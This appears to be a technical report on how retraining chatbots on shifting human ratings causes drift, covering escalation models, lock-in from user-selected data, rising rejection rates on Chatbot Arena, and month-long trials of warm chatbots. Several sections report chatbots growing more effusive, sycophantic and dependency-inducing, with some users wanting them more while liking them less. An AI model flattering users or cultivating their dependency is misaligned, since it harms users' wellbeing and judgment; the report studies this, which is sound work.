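In the two-style example, boredom pushes back: the more playful answers users get, the less they want another. Some reactions don't push back in this way. Let x be the intensity of some quality, such as how effusive a chatbot's praise is, and let r be the intensity that people are used to. Suppose they rate an answer at

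2(x − r) − (x − r)²

People like praise that is slightly warmer than usual and dislike praise that is much warmer. Their rating peaks at 1 when x = r + 1, where x is the intensity of the praise and r is the intensity they are used to. A policy trained on these reactions therefore gives praise at r + 1. People adapt, r rises to x, and approval returns to 0. When reactions are collected again, people want praise one step warmer still. After ten rounds, the intensity has risen by 10 and settled approval is still 0.

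Retraining never reaches a stable point, because at every intensity the audience prefers a slightly higher one. If a release lowers the intensity by 1, people rate it at −3 at first, so an ordinary launch test would reject it, even though ratings would return to 0 as people adapted.

If people adapt fully between rounds, the drift is one step per re-collection, so collecting twice as often doubles its speed. If they adapt gradually, the speed has a limit. Suppose the gap between x and r shrinks by 63% a month. Over a year, the results are roughly as follows:

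| Re-collection | Rise in intensity over a year | Approval just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| Every month | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| Four times a month | 10.6 | 0.95 |

The model drifts fastest under the most frequent retraining schedule, and approval is also highest, because users never have time to get used to one release before the next arrives. If the developers then stopped retraining, approval would fall to 0 and intensity would stay high.

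A penalty can stop this drift if it refers to something fixed. Suppose the policy maximises the rating minus c·x², so that it pays for its distance from an original intensity of 0. Each round then gives

x(next) = (1 + r) / (1 + c)

and the intensity converges to 1/c. With c = 0.5 it stops at 2, and with c = 0.1 at 10. People's settled approval is 0 at either level, as it was at the start, so the whole rise has gained nothing. For this penalised objective, the performatively optimal intensity is 0.

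Now suppose the penalty is c(x − r)², where r, the intensity people have adapted to, is also the intensity of the previous release. Each round then raises the intensity by 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the intensity rises by only 0.1 per round, but it keeps rising indefinitely. Developers who use each release as the reference model for the next face a similar problem. Each release stays close to the one before it, so comparing any two consecutive releases would not show how far the chatbot has moved from the original.

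In the two-style example, by contrast, a moving reference is safe if the steps are small enough, because the users' boredom brings the policy back to 0.6. The choice of reference matters most when the audience's reactions don't limit the policy's drift in this way.

### What survives when the system has a strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. His running example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. The average outcome has two parts,

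a·f* + b·f

where f* is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and f is the current prediction. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two. If developers retrain with a penalty δ on large predictions, the next prediction is

f(next) = (a·f* + b·f) / (1 + δ)

This converges to a/(1 + δ − b) times f* whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the influence is. If a click is 10% quality and 90% prominence, retraining still converges to quality, even with no penalty. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds. In general the final predictions have the wrong scale, but they rank the videos correctly.

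The escalation example has the same form, with a·f* = 1, b = 1 and δ = c. Hardt's formula gives 1/c, as before, and with no penalty there is no stable point. But here the stable signal is people's constant wish for slightly more than they are used to. Retraining finds that signal accurately, so the chatbot becomes more effusive even if developers didn't want that. The result is reassuring only if the part of people's reactions that doesn't depend on the system is the part developers care about.

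The ranking is also guaranteed to hold only if the system's influence is equally strong for every item. Hardt shows that when the influence varies and there is no penalty, each item's final prediction is its stable part divided by its own value of 1 − b. Suppose two styles have stable parts of 8 and 6, and that high predictions lead to more exposure and so to boredom, with b = −0.8 for the first style and −0.1 for the second. The final predictions are about 4.4 and 5.5, which reverses the order. The new order may well be right for a chatbot that people use every day, but they would rank the styles the other way at first sight.

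Developers can estimate the strength of the feedback from three consecutive releases. In the two-style example with η = 0.1, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, so the steps are −0.2 and −0.1, and the second is half the first. If each later step is also half the one before, the total movement will be −0.2/(1 − 0.5) = −0.4, and developers can estimate the end point as 0.6 without retraining again. In the escalation example without a penalty, the steps are all the same size, so there is no end point. If the steps grow, the system is diverging. This method works only if people react to each release in the same way and have time to settle. Hardt notes that when the audience's response changes over time, the ratio between steps no longer measures the feedback alone.

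### When exposure breeds liking

The mere exposure effect, in which people like a style more as they see more of it, reverses the sign of the feedback. Suppose style A has an appeal of 6 + 2s and style B an appeal of 7 + 2s, where s is again the style's share of recent answers. B is better at any given level of familiarity. When users are used to a share p of style A, its lead over B is 4p − 3. The styles are equally appealing at p = 0.75, but retraining moves the policy away from that point, however small the steps. If 80% of the answers are in style A, users prefer A, and retraining raises its share until it reaches 1. Appeal then settles at 8, whereas an all-B chatbot would have reached 9.

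Fresh data can't correct this lock-in, because users of the all-A chatbot rate A at 8 and B at 7, and those ratings accurately reflect their reactions. Only people who had used a style-B chatbot for some time could tell the developers what they were missing.

Wei and colleagues model this kind of audience for image and text generators that developers retrain on the outputs users select. Their model has two equations. If users choose from a very large set of outputs, the share p(x) of each kind of output x changes as follows:

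p(next)(x) = (1 − m)·p_ref(x) + m·p(x)·e^(τ·w·φ(x)) / Z

Here m is the proportion of training data that users selected, and the rest comes from a fixed reference set p_ref of real examples. The vector φ(x) describes the features of an output and w describes the users' taste, so w·φ(x) is high when the two match. The number τ sets how sharply people choose, and Z makes the selected shares add up to one. The users' taste then moves a fraction b of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

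w(next) = (1 − b)·w + b·(average φ under the new model)

When all the data is user-selected (m = 1), the first equation has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the previous model as the reference, so the reference again moves each round. Each round multiplies the odds of a favoured output by the same kind of factor, so a small lead compounds. The model can stop changing only if users find every kind of output it still produces equally attractive. If one kind of output starts with a large enough share and matches users' taste closely enough, it takes over completely.

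Real data provides a fixed reference. Wei and colleagues prove that if m is small enough, every starting point leads to the same, unique equilibrium. The lock-in requires selection by users. In Hardt's analysis of language models that developers retrain on unselected outputs, any constant share of real data eventually brings the model back to the real distribution. Even with no real data, an idealised model would stay as it was.

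The aeroplane experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. According to the equations alone, with τ = 5 and a preference for aeroplanes only, selection multiplies the odds of an aeroplane by about 148, which would raise their share from 10% to 94% in a single round. The real generator changed more slowly, probably because a short round of training doesn't make it match its new data exactly.

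With less user-selected data, the takeover was weaker. When half the data was user-selected, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of all images. In a similar run on news articles with GPT-2, an early language model, simulated readers who preferred sport drove sport's share above 90% in ten rounds.

The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep four classes of image above 8% each. When half the training data was reference data drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. All four stayed above 8% when only a third was reference data but it was chosen to favour those classes.

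When Wei and colleagues let users' tastes adapt 30 times as fast as in the main runs, lock-in took longer. At first the generator still produced a balanced mix of images, and the users' taste for aeroplanes weakened as their preferences moved towards that mix. But aeroplanes still became more common, and as they did, the users' taste for them returned and aeroplanes resumed taking over the output.

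However, the model can't describe an audience that tires of aeroplanes, because users in it always move towards what they are shown. The variants that Wei and colleagues suggest for future work only limit or slow that movement.

Curmei and colleagues simulated both kinds of audience with the same recommender, which updated its estimate of the user's taste after every rating. In one version, exposure to an item made the user like it more. When the recommender always chose the item with the highest predicted rating, it kept repeating one item, and the user's taste moved towards that item. In another version, users compared each item with a running average of their past ratings, and their tastes moved towards items that were better than expected and away from those that were worse.

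That second audience's interest rose and collapsed in cycles. When a user enjoyed an item, the recommender repeated it and the user liked it even more. But the user's expectations rose too, until the item no longer exceeded them. A slight disappointment then pushed the user's taste away from the item. The recommender kept offering it, and ratings kept falling until the user had lost interest in everything. Once expectations had fallen far enough, another item came as a pleasant surprise and the cycle began again.

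Curmei and colleagues repeated the simulations with a recommender that could see the user's true preferences at every step, and the same patterns appeared. The cycles persisted even with this information because the recommender acted only on what the user liked at that moment. They did not test the models on data from real users, and they found no sign of such cycles in the psychological studies they reviewed.

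## Votes on unchanged chatbots, 2023 to 2024

Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors to the Chatbot Arena website repeatedly judged many of the same models. A visitor typed a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and picked the better answer, called a tie, or voted that "both are bad". The site chose the two models and revealed their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation couldn't influence the result. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each.

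Chen and colleagues used the voting log to examine the common complaint that a chatbot has got worse since launch. Sometimes it has, because a company can replace the model behind a product name. They therefore kept only votes on pairs of "frozen" models, whose versions never changed. Of the 129 models on the site, 33 were dated releases that their makers promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 had published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The other 23 had names that could refer to a changing model. Excluding those left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

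Their main calculation fits a line to these votes:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = a constant for each pair + β × months since May 2023

The constant, known as a pair fixed effect, accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. Without it, the arrival of better models would lower the number of rejections and hide any change in the voters.

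### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Most of the evidence comes from short, overlapping series, because voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024 and half the votes belong to pairs that were on the site together for about two months or less. But a simpler comparison gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 points a month.

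Meanwhile, the models on offer were improving. A model picked at random from the August 2024 comparisons would have an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Something other than the voters could have caused the rise. For example, people may have begun to ask harder questions. However, adjusting for language, subject and seven labels of difficulty barely changed the estimate, and on easy English prompts the rise was still 1.30 points a month. These labels are coarse, and the log contains no text. Prompts that recurred very often come closer to holding the questions fixed. The estimate for those prompts was 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so the true value could be zero.

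Companies may also have changed the hidden instructions or settings of a frozen model. That would usually change the length of its answers, but rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month among models whose answers stayed the same length. LMSYS itself edited the voting page 56 times, and the rise was 1.03 points a month when counting only the trend between edits. In the last week of the log, traffic surged and rejections jumped by almost 9 points, far too suddenly for a slowly rising standard to explain. Without that week, the main estimate falls to 1.56 points a month. Rejections rose in all 28 such checks, but the estimates ranged from about 1 to 2.6 points a month, so the speed of the rise is much less certain than its direction.

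The rise could also have come from a change in who voted, with enthusiasts voting first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues tracked how the same voters' judgements changed over time. Among 24,508 voters who appeared in the log over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, though from only 11,642 votes. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote rejected both answers also rose, by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so it may count a whole office as one voter or one person as several.

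The quality of the previous pair of models, which is close to random because the site picks them, had almost no effect on a voter's next verdict. If anything, the same voter was slightly milder after seeing a strong model. This suggests that voters' standards build up over many encounters with chatbots, including elsewhere, since newcomers arrived with the same standards.

Better chatbots are a plausible cause of the rising standard, but the log doesn't record which other systems people had used. The average rating of the models on the site also rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. Boredom with one chatbot's manner fits less well, because the standard rose in comparisons involving nearly every model. Weariness with chatbot prose in general remains possible, since both answers in every comparison came from chatbots.

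The log ends in August 2024, and the site's raw figures have since improved. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports that among the top 25 models, voters rejected both answers in 17–20% of comparisons before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and later about 9%. Those models kept changing, so the fall doesn't mean that voters became more lenient, and their standard may have kept rising while the models improved faster. Gostev says that people's expectations and prompts have both shifted.

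### Which answer is better

In 2024, voters rejected more pairs of answers outright, but their choices between two answers hardly changed. The table gives the monthly change in percentage points for the same pair of models.

| Verdict | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

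The stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes (those that picked a winner) both at the start of 2024 and in August. The 95% interval for the total change in its share over that period was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, the stronger model's share would have drifted towards a half.

The stronger model's share of the votes at first fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then stayed 4 to 6 points below it from December 2023. Few people voted in the early months, and on only a small set of early models, so the fall may reflect the particular pairs they compared. Still, the evidence that voters' relative judgment of the models was stable covers only the period from December 2023.

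A rising threshold doesn't have to leave the stronger model's share unchanged, because it changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote. It does so under one standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats the quality a voter perceives as the answer's score plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). With such errors, which answer wins is independent of how good the winner is. Raising the threshold therefore removes decisive votes for both models in equal proportion. If k is the threshold, the chance that both answers fall short is

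exp( −(e^r(a) + e^r(b)) · e^(−k) )

By this formula, a rise from 15.5% to 23.3% means that k went up by about 0.25. The percentage would have risen as much if the threshold had stayed the same and both answers had been replaced with ones that would lose to the originals 56% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats all prompts and voters as alike, and allowing for their differences would probably make the rise in k larger.

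### What a moving standard does to training labels

A reward model trained only on the decisive votes of 2024 would not have reflected the rising standard. Giving old comparisons less weight, as Son and colleagues propose, would have done little to improve judgments of which model was stronger, and would have reduced the amount of useful data.

Developers can reintroduce the drift, however, if they count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues do when calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and 64% of all votes are decisive. Its overall score is then 61%, a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.43. If the decisive share falls to 50%, its score drops to 58% and the gap to 0.34, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed. The ranking stays the same, but a policy trained on the smaller gap gets less additional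 reward for producing the better answers.

Thumbs-up labels depend directly on the standard. A simple model of them is

P(thumbs-up for y at time t) = σ(r(x, y) − k(t))

where k(t) is the standard at the time. If all the labels come from one week, k is the same for every answer and has no effect on which policy is best. Labels from different years cause trouble because developers change their chatbots over time, so the date and the style of an answer tend to go together. Suppose a chatbot was playful in 2023, when 80% of its answers got a thumbs-up, and plain in 2024, when equally good answers got 70%. A reward model that ignores dates attributes the difference to style and puts playful answers ahead by 0.54. With a KL weight of 0.1, that would multiply the odds of a playful answer by about 220. The policy would return to its old style only because people had been easier to please when it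 was in use.

Fixed cut-offs also go out of date. For thresholding and filtering, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends reward models that score one image at a time, even though these are trained on pairwise choices. Only the differences between such scores are meaningful, so developers must add a calibration step to convert the scores into probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. If they calibrate a filter to pass answers that at least 80% of people accept, and people's standard then rises by 0.54 in log-odds, the filter will also pass answers that only 70% accept.

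Speech synthesis researchers have met the same problem with ratings. Listeners score each voice from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took voices from a 2013 competition, added four modern systems, and had listeners rate them all together. The old voices scored a full point lower than they had originally. Their ranking stayed the same, but a statistically significant difference between two of them disappeared. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore get the gaps between answers wrong as well as the overall level.

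Listeners' scores can fall this much even without years of progress between tests. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took the 187 systems from an earlier test and played new listeners only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11. One system's score fell by 1.28 points when it was the worst of eleven. Nobody had given any of those eleven the lowest mark in the full test, but many of the new listeners did. This doesn't conflict with the finding that a single strong pair on Chatbot Arena barely changes the next verdict, because each listener here heard about 180 samples.

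When people have rated old synthetic voices again, the rankings have changed much less than the scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had 304 people rate systems from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. For each competition, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original, while the scores typically differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Rankings of closely matched systems were less stable. Among the eleven best systems in the 2023 experiment, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.31, though the systems that swapped places were ones the original test had not clearly separated.

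### Frozen pairs as an anchor

The drift on Chatbot Arena was similar across models, so researchers can measure it on some models and subtract it from others. Chen and colleagues did this for eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how much rejections rose each month on pairs without it, then subtracted that rise from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to be getting significantly worse before the correction, but only three did afterwards, and one seemed to be improving.

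A developer could use the same method to check a new release. If users reject 15% of a chatbot's answers in one round and 21% in the next, while rejections of the frozen reference pairs rise by 5 points, only 1 point of the increase is attributable to the chatbot itself. For a reward model trained on thumbs-up labels, the developer can use the reference pairs to estimate k(t) in each round. Chen and colleagues suggest saving complete prompts and answers for this purpose, because even a frozen model gets new questions.

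The subtraction removes everything that affects all pairs alike, including harder prompts and changes to the voting page, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. Anchors can also fail if the items around them change. In one type of speech test, listeners rate several samples together with a reference recording and at least one fixed anchor. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the ADAPT research centre's summary of later work by Le Maguer, King and Harte, recommends such tests as more robust than mean opinion scores. But Cooper and Yamagishi describe earlier experiments in which the scores shifted with the number of good and bad samples in the test, even though the anchors stayed the same.

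Developers may not want to remove all of the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, their dissatisfaction is real, and a corrected figure hides it. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting one figure against the fixed standard and another against the current one.

A single correction for all answers fails when people tire of only one style. Suppose rejections of playful answers rise by 10 points, rejections of plain answers don't change, and the reference set contains equal numbers of each. The measured drift is then 5 points. After the correction, playful answers appear only 5 points worse, and plain answers appear 5 points better. Developers would need separate reference items for each style, and would then have to decide whether to remove a style's loss of appeal as drift or have the reward model learn it as a change of taste.

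### Stable rankings and changing tastes

People's taste in style can reverse without affecting the stronger model's share of decisive votes. Suppose every pair has one playful model and one plain one, and the stronger model is the playful one in half the pairs. The content of its answers gives the stronger model a lead of 0.7 in log-odds. At first, voters prefer playfulness, so that lead grows by 0.4 when the stronger model is playful and shrinks by 0.4 when it is plain. It then wins 75% of the time when playful and 57% when plain, for an average of 66%. If voters later prefer plainness by the same amount, the two percentages swap and the average is still 66%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share could hide such offsetting changes.

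Two analyses of Chatbot Arena measured taste in style more directly. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so each feature gets its own score alongside the models' scores. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with emoji and tone as extra features.

| Feature | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 |
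|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

By these figures, an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% better odds of winning in 2024 and 27% in 2025. This similarity doesn't establish that taste stayed the same, because the models, the voters and the other features in the formula all differed between the two analyses, and each figure is only an average over its own set of votes.

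Neither analysis measured flattery. The closest result is the 2025 finding on tone, in which very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That finding shows a preference at only one point in time, and the very positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

More recent votes come from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government opened in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from the site. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for length, other formatting and vocabulary. They resampled the votes by calendar week to estimate this figure's uncertainty, but did not estimate whether it changed over time.

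When people voted after a single question, more bold text went with 16% better odds of winning, but after two or more questions the figure was only 3%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues don't claim that longer conversations cause people to care less about bold text, because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have received different answers to begin with.

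The Chatbot Arena log could provide a better test for length, since it records the date of every vote and the length of both answers. Researchers could estimate a score for length in each month for the same pair of frozen models. To do the same for flattery, they would need the text of the answers, which the log doesn't contain.

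## Trials in which people used the same chatbot for a month

Visitors to Chatbot Arena saw a new pair of anonymous models in each comparison, so their votes can't show how a person's view of one chatbot changes with use. Measuring that requires the same people to return to the same chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version of a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest made jokes, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and took an interest in the user's life, while the coldest were formal and stayed on topic.

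### How a steering vector sets the warmth

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector v is one more list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's behaviour in a particular direction:

new activations = old activations + λ·v

Kirk and colleagues did this at layer 31 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The model behaves as usual when λ is 0, more warmly when λ is positive, and more coldly when λ is negative. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

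To find v, they had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. They left the weights of Llama alone and adjusted only v, so as to maximise the average of

log σ( d·β·[ log( P_d(warm) / P(warm) ) − log( P_d(cold) / P(cold) ) ] )

P is the probability that the unaltered model gives a reply, and P_d is that probability after adding d·v. Because d is randomly set to +1 or −1, adding v has to favour warm replies and subtracting it has to favour cold ones. This is the DPO formula with a single vector in place of a new policy.

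An instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models that had only an instruction changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's changed by less than 0.25. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose linearly with λ and that the replies stayed coherent.

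The vector changes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, as well as friendliness. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used milder settings, but people who tired of a warm version may have tired partly of how much it agreed with them.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether participants discussed their own emotional lives or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Afterwards people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Memory made almost no difference to these ratings. On Fridays participants also answered questions about attachment. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed until the end of the study. Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool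 had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold versions of the chatbot.

### Ratings over twenty sessions

After the first session, people with a warm version (λ above zero) rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

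Habituation can explain why ratings of the warm versions fell, and also why ratings of the cold versions rose, if the cold versions irritated people at first. The rise could also come from mere exposure, or from people learning what a terse chatbot is good for. Adaptation-level theory would explain both changes. Each person is used to only one version, so scores for warm and cold versions both drift towards the middle. In that case, part of the change is in how people use the scale, not in how much they enjoy the conversations. The trial can't separate these explanations because nobody tried a second version at the end.

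Averaged over the month, the most engaging warmth setting was λ = 0.5, and λ = 1 put people off. The most engaging setting probably also fell over time. In the statistical model that Kirk and colleagues fitted, each further session lowers ratings at warm settings relative to cold ones, which moves the peak towards colder settings. For comparison, an automated grader judged the median chatbot released in 2025 to be about as warm as λ = 0.28.

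The effect of topic reversed over time. At first, people who talked about their emotions found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did, but this gap shrank by 0.22 points a session. At that rate, it disappeared by about the thirteenth session, and by the twentieth the people who talked about their emotions found the chatbot 1.6 points less engaging. A reward model trained on first sessions would get both the direction and the size of this later difference wrong.

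The warm and cold versions, by contrast, scored within a quarter of a point of each other on helpfulness on average, and the gap between them didn't change significantly over the month. Here too, ratings of emotional conversations fell relative to those of political ones, by 0.28 points a session. How useful participants found the chatbot thus depended on what they used it for and hardly at all on its warmth.

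### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues treated the ratings of likeability and engagingness as measures of liking. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, based on how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

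Separation distress was 6 points higher with warm versions of the chatbot than with cold ones. It grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. The score for how much people felt the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week overall. It fell faster with the warm versions but was still higher with those than with the cold ones.

Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a bond that deepened over the month. Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which took time and brought no extra pay. After a month, 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Some of these goodbyes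 may have been politeness, since they were also common with the coldest version and, averaged over all settings, participants said goodbye to warm versions no more often than to cold ones.

After using a warm version of the chatbot for a month, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future than people who had used a cold version. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

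For most participants, liking and wanting did not diverge. Kirk and colleagues fitted one line to each participant's liking and another to their wanting, then grouped participants by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of users who came to want the chatbot more and like it less as showing signs of dependency. Warm versions produced about one additional such user for every 23 people, and warm versions combined with emotional topics produced one for every 11. The classification uses only whether each person's wanting and liking trended up or down, so someone whose liking barely fell counts the same as someone who became thoroughly bored.

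### What a refreshed reward model would learn

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies usually train on overestimate people's lasting approval of warmth. A frozen reward model based on first sessions would correctly favour warm answers over cold ones, but by too much. Suppose developers count an 11-point lead as a reward gap of 1 and train with a KL weight of 0.5. Training on first-session ratings then multiplies the odds of a warm answer by about 7.4, while training on ratings from the twentieth session multiplies them by about 2.1. Training on engagingness ratings re-collected after a month would therefore produce a cooler chatbot than the original training did, though still warmer than the reference model.

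Asking the same people other questions in the same weeks would support different conclusions. The figures for understanding and sadness in this table are estimated from the average lead over the month and the fitted weekly change.

| What users rate | Warm versions' lead at the start | Lead after four weeks | Effect of refreshing on the reward for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 11 | 4 | Much weaker |
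| Feeling understood by it | 11 | 9 | Slightly weaker |
| Helpfulness | about 0 | about 0 | None |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | 5 | 7 | Stronger |

Developers may well reward return visits, though few would deliberately reward users' sadness at parting from a chatbot. People return both because they enjoy the chatbot and because they would miss it. A reward model trained on visits could therefore favour warmth more with each refresh, even as users enjoyed that warmth less.

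The two kinds of reaction would also behave differently under repeated retraining. Exposure to warmth reduces its lead in engagingness, much as playful answers lose their appeal in the two-style example, so retraining on engagingness would favor warmth less as users got more of it. Exposure increases warmth's lead in sadness and in the wish for more AI companionship, which is the pattern that leads to lock-in. The trial covers only the first half of such a loop, since nobody retrained the chatbot on its users' changed reactions. Ratings cannot settle which of these reactions ought to count.

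In the trial, each group rated its own chatbot after weeks of adapting to it. Comparing those ratings across groups is the right way to look for the performatively optimal level of warmth, but developers normally re-collect a different kind of data. They show regular users of a single chatbot a warm answer and a cold one and ask which is better. People used to warmth might find the cold answer refreshing or rude, and the 4-point lead at the end of the month doesn't predict which answer they would choose.

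### Trials in which ratings rose

In several other trials, people came to think better of their chatbot. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. They gave an active group of 89 people a subscription to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and asked them to discuss personal matters with the chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. A comparison group of 60 carried on as usual. Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. Satisfaction and perceived empathy also rose more in the active group, but dependence rose no faster.

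Much of this may come from participants getting used to a new product. The active group started out less satisfied than the comparison group (3.4 against 3.7 out of 5), so it had more room to improve. ChatGPT had the lowest empathy score at the start and the largest rise. Among active participants, attachment rose less in those who already used AI more than once a week than in newcomers, which would be expected if the regular users had partly adapted before the study. A quarter of participants dropped out, so the final figures may leave out some people who were disappointed.

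Shorter exposure also tends to raise ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions had information about the user from a questionnaire or earlier conversations, and others had none. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful, at about the same pace whether or not it had information about them. Only their ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed level. If ratings commonly rise in the first week, developers who collect them again after a few days could see approval growing and conclude that users will keep liking a style.

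A larger group used an ordinary assistant for longer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had over 3,000 American voters use a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks before the main experiment began. The average rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of how engaging the cold versions were rose by about the same share of the scale. The study had no second version for comparison during these weeks, so the increases could be due to familiarity, better use of the tool, or something outside the study.

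These results are consistent with the decline that Kirk and colleagues found. Participants in that study grew tired of warm versions and fonder of cold ones. An ordinary assistant that people use for planning trips and checking facts may be closer to the cold versions, so users could grow fonder of it even if they tire of friendlier chatbots.

One result conflicts with theirs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants given a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o (a release from November 2024, not the flattering update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025). They felt increasingly understood by the neutral version over the three weeks, and this feeling rose faster with the sycophantic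 one, whereas in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it fell, and fell faster with warmth. Other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

The two trials differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about understanding after every conversation, while Kirk and colleagues combined three weekly questions about connection, awareness and understanding. The models and topics also differed, since half of the British participants were arguing about policy. Agreement may also keep its appeal longer than chattiness. The chatbot's own jokes and claimed experiences become familiar, but agreement applies to whatever new problem the user brings. No trial has varied agreement and chattiness separately over several weeks.

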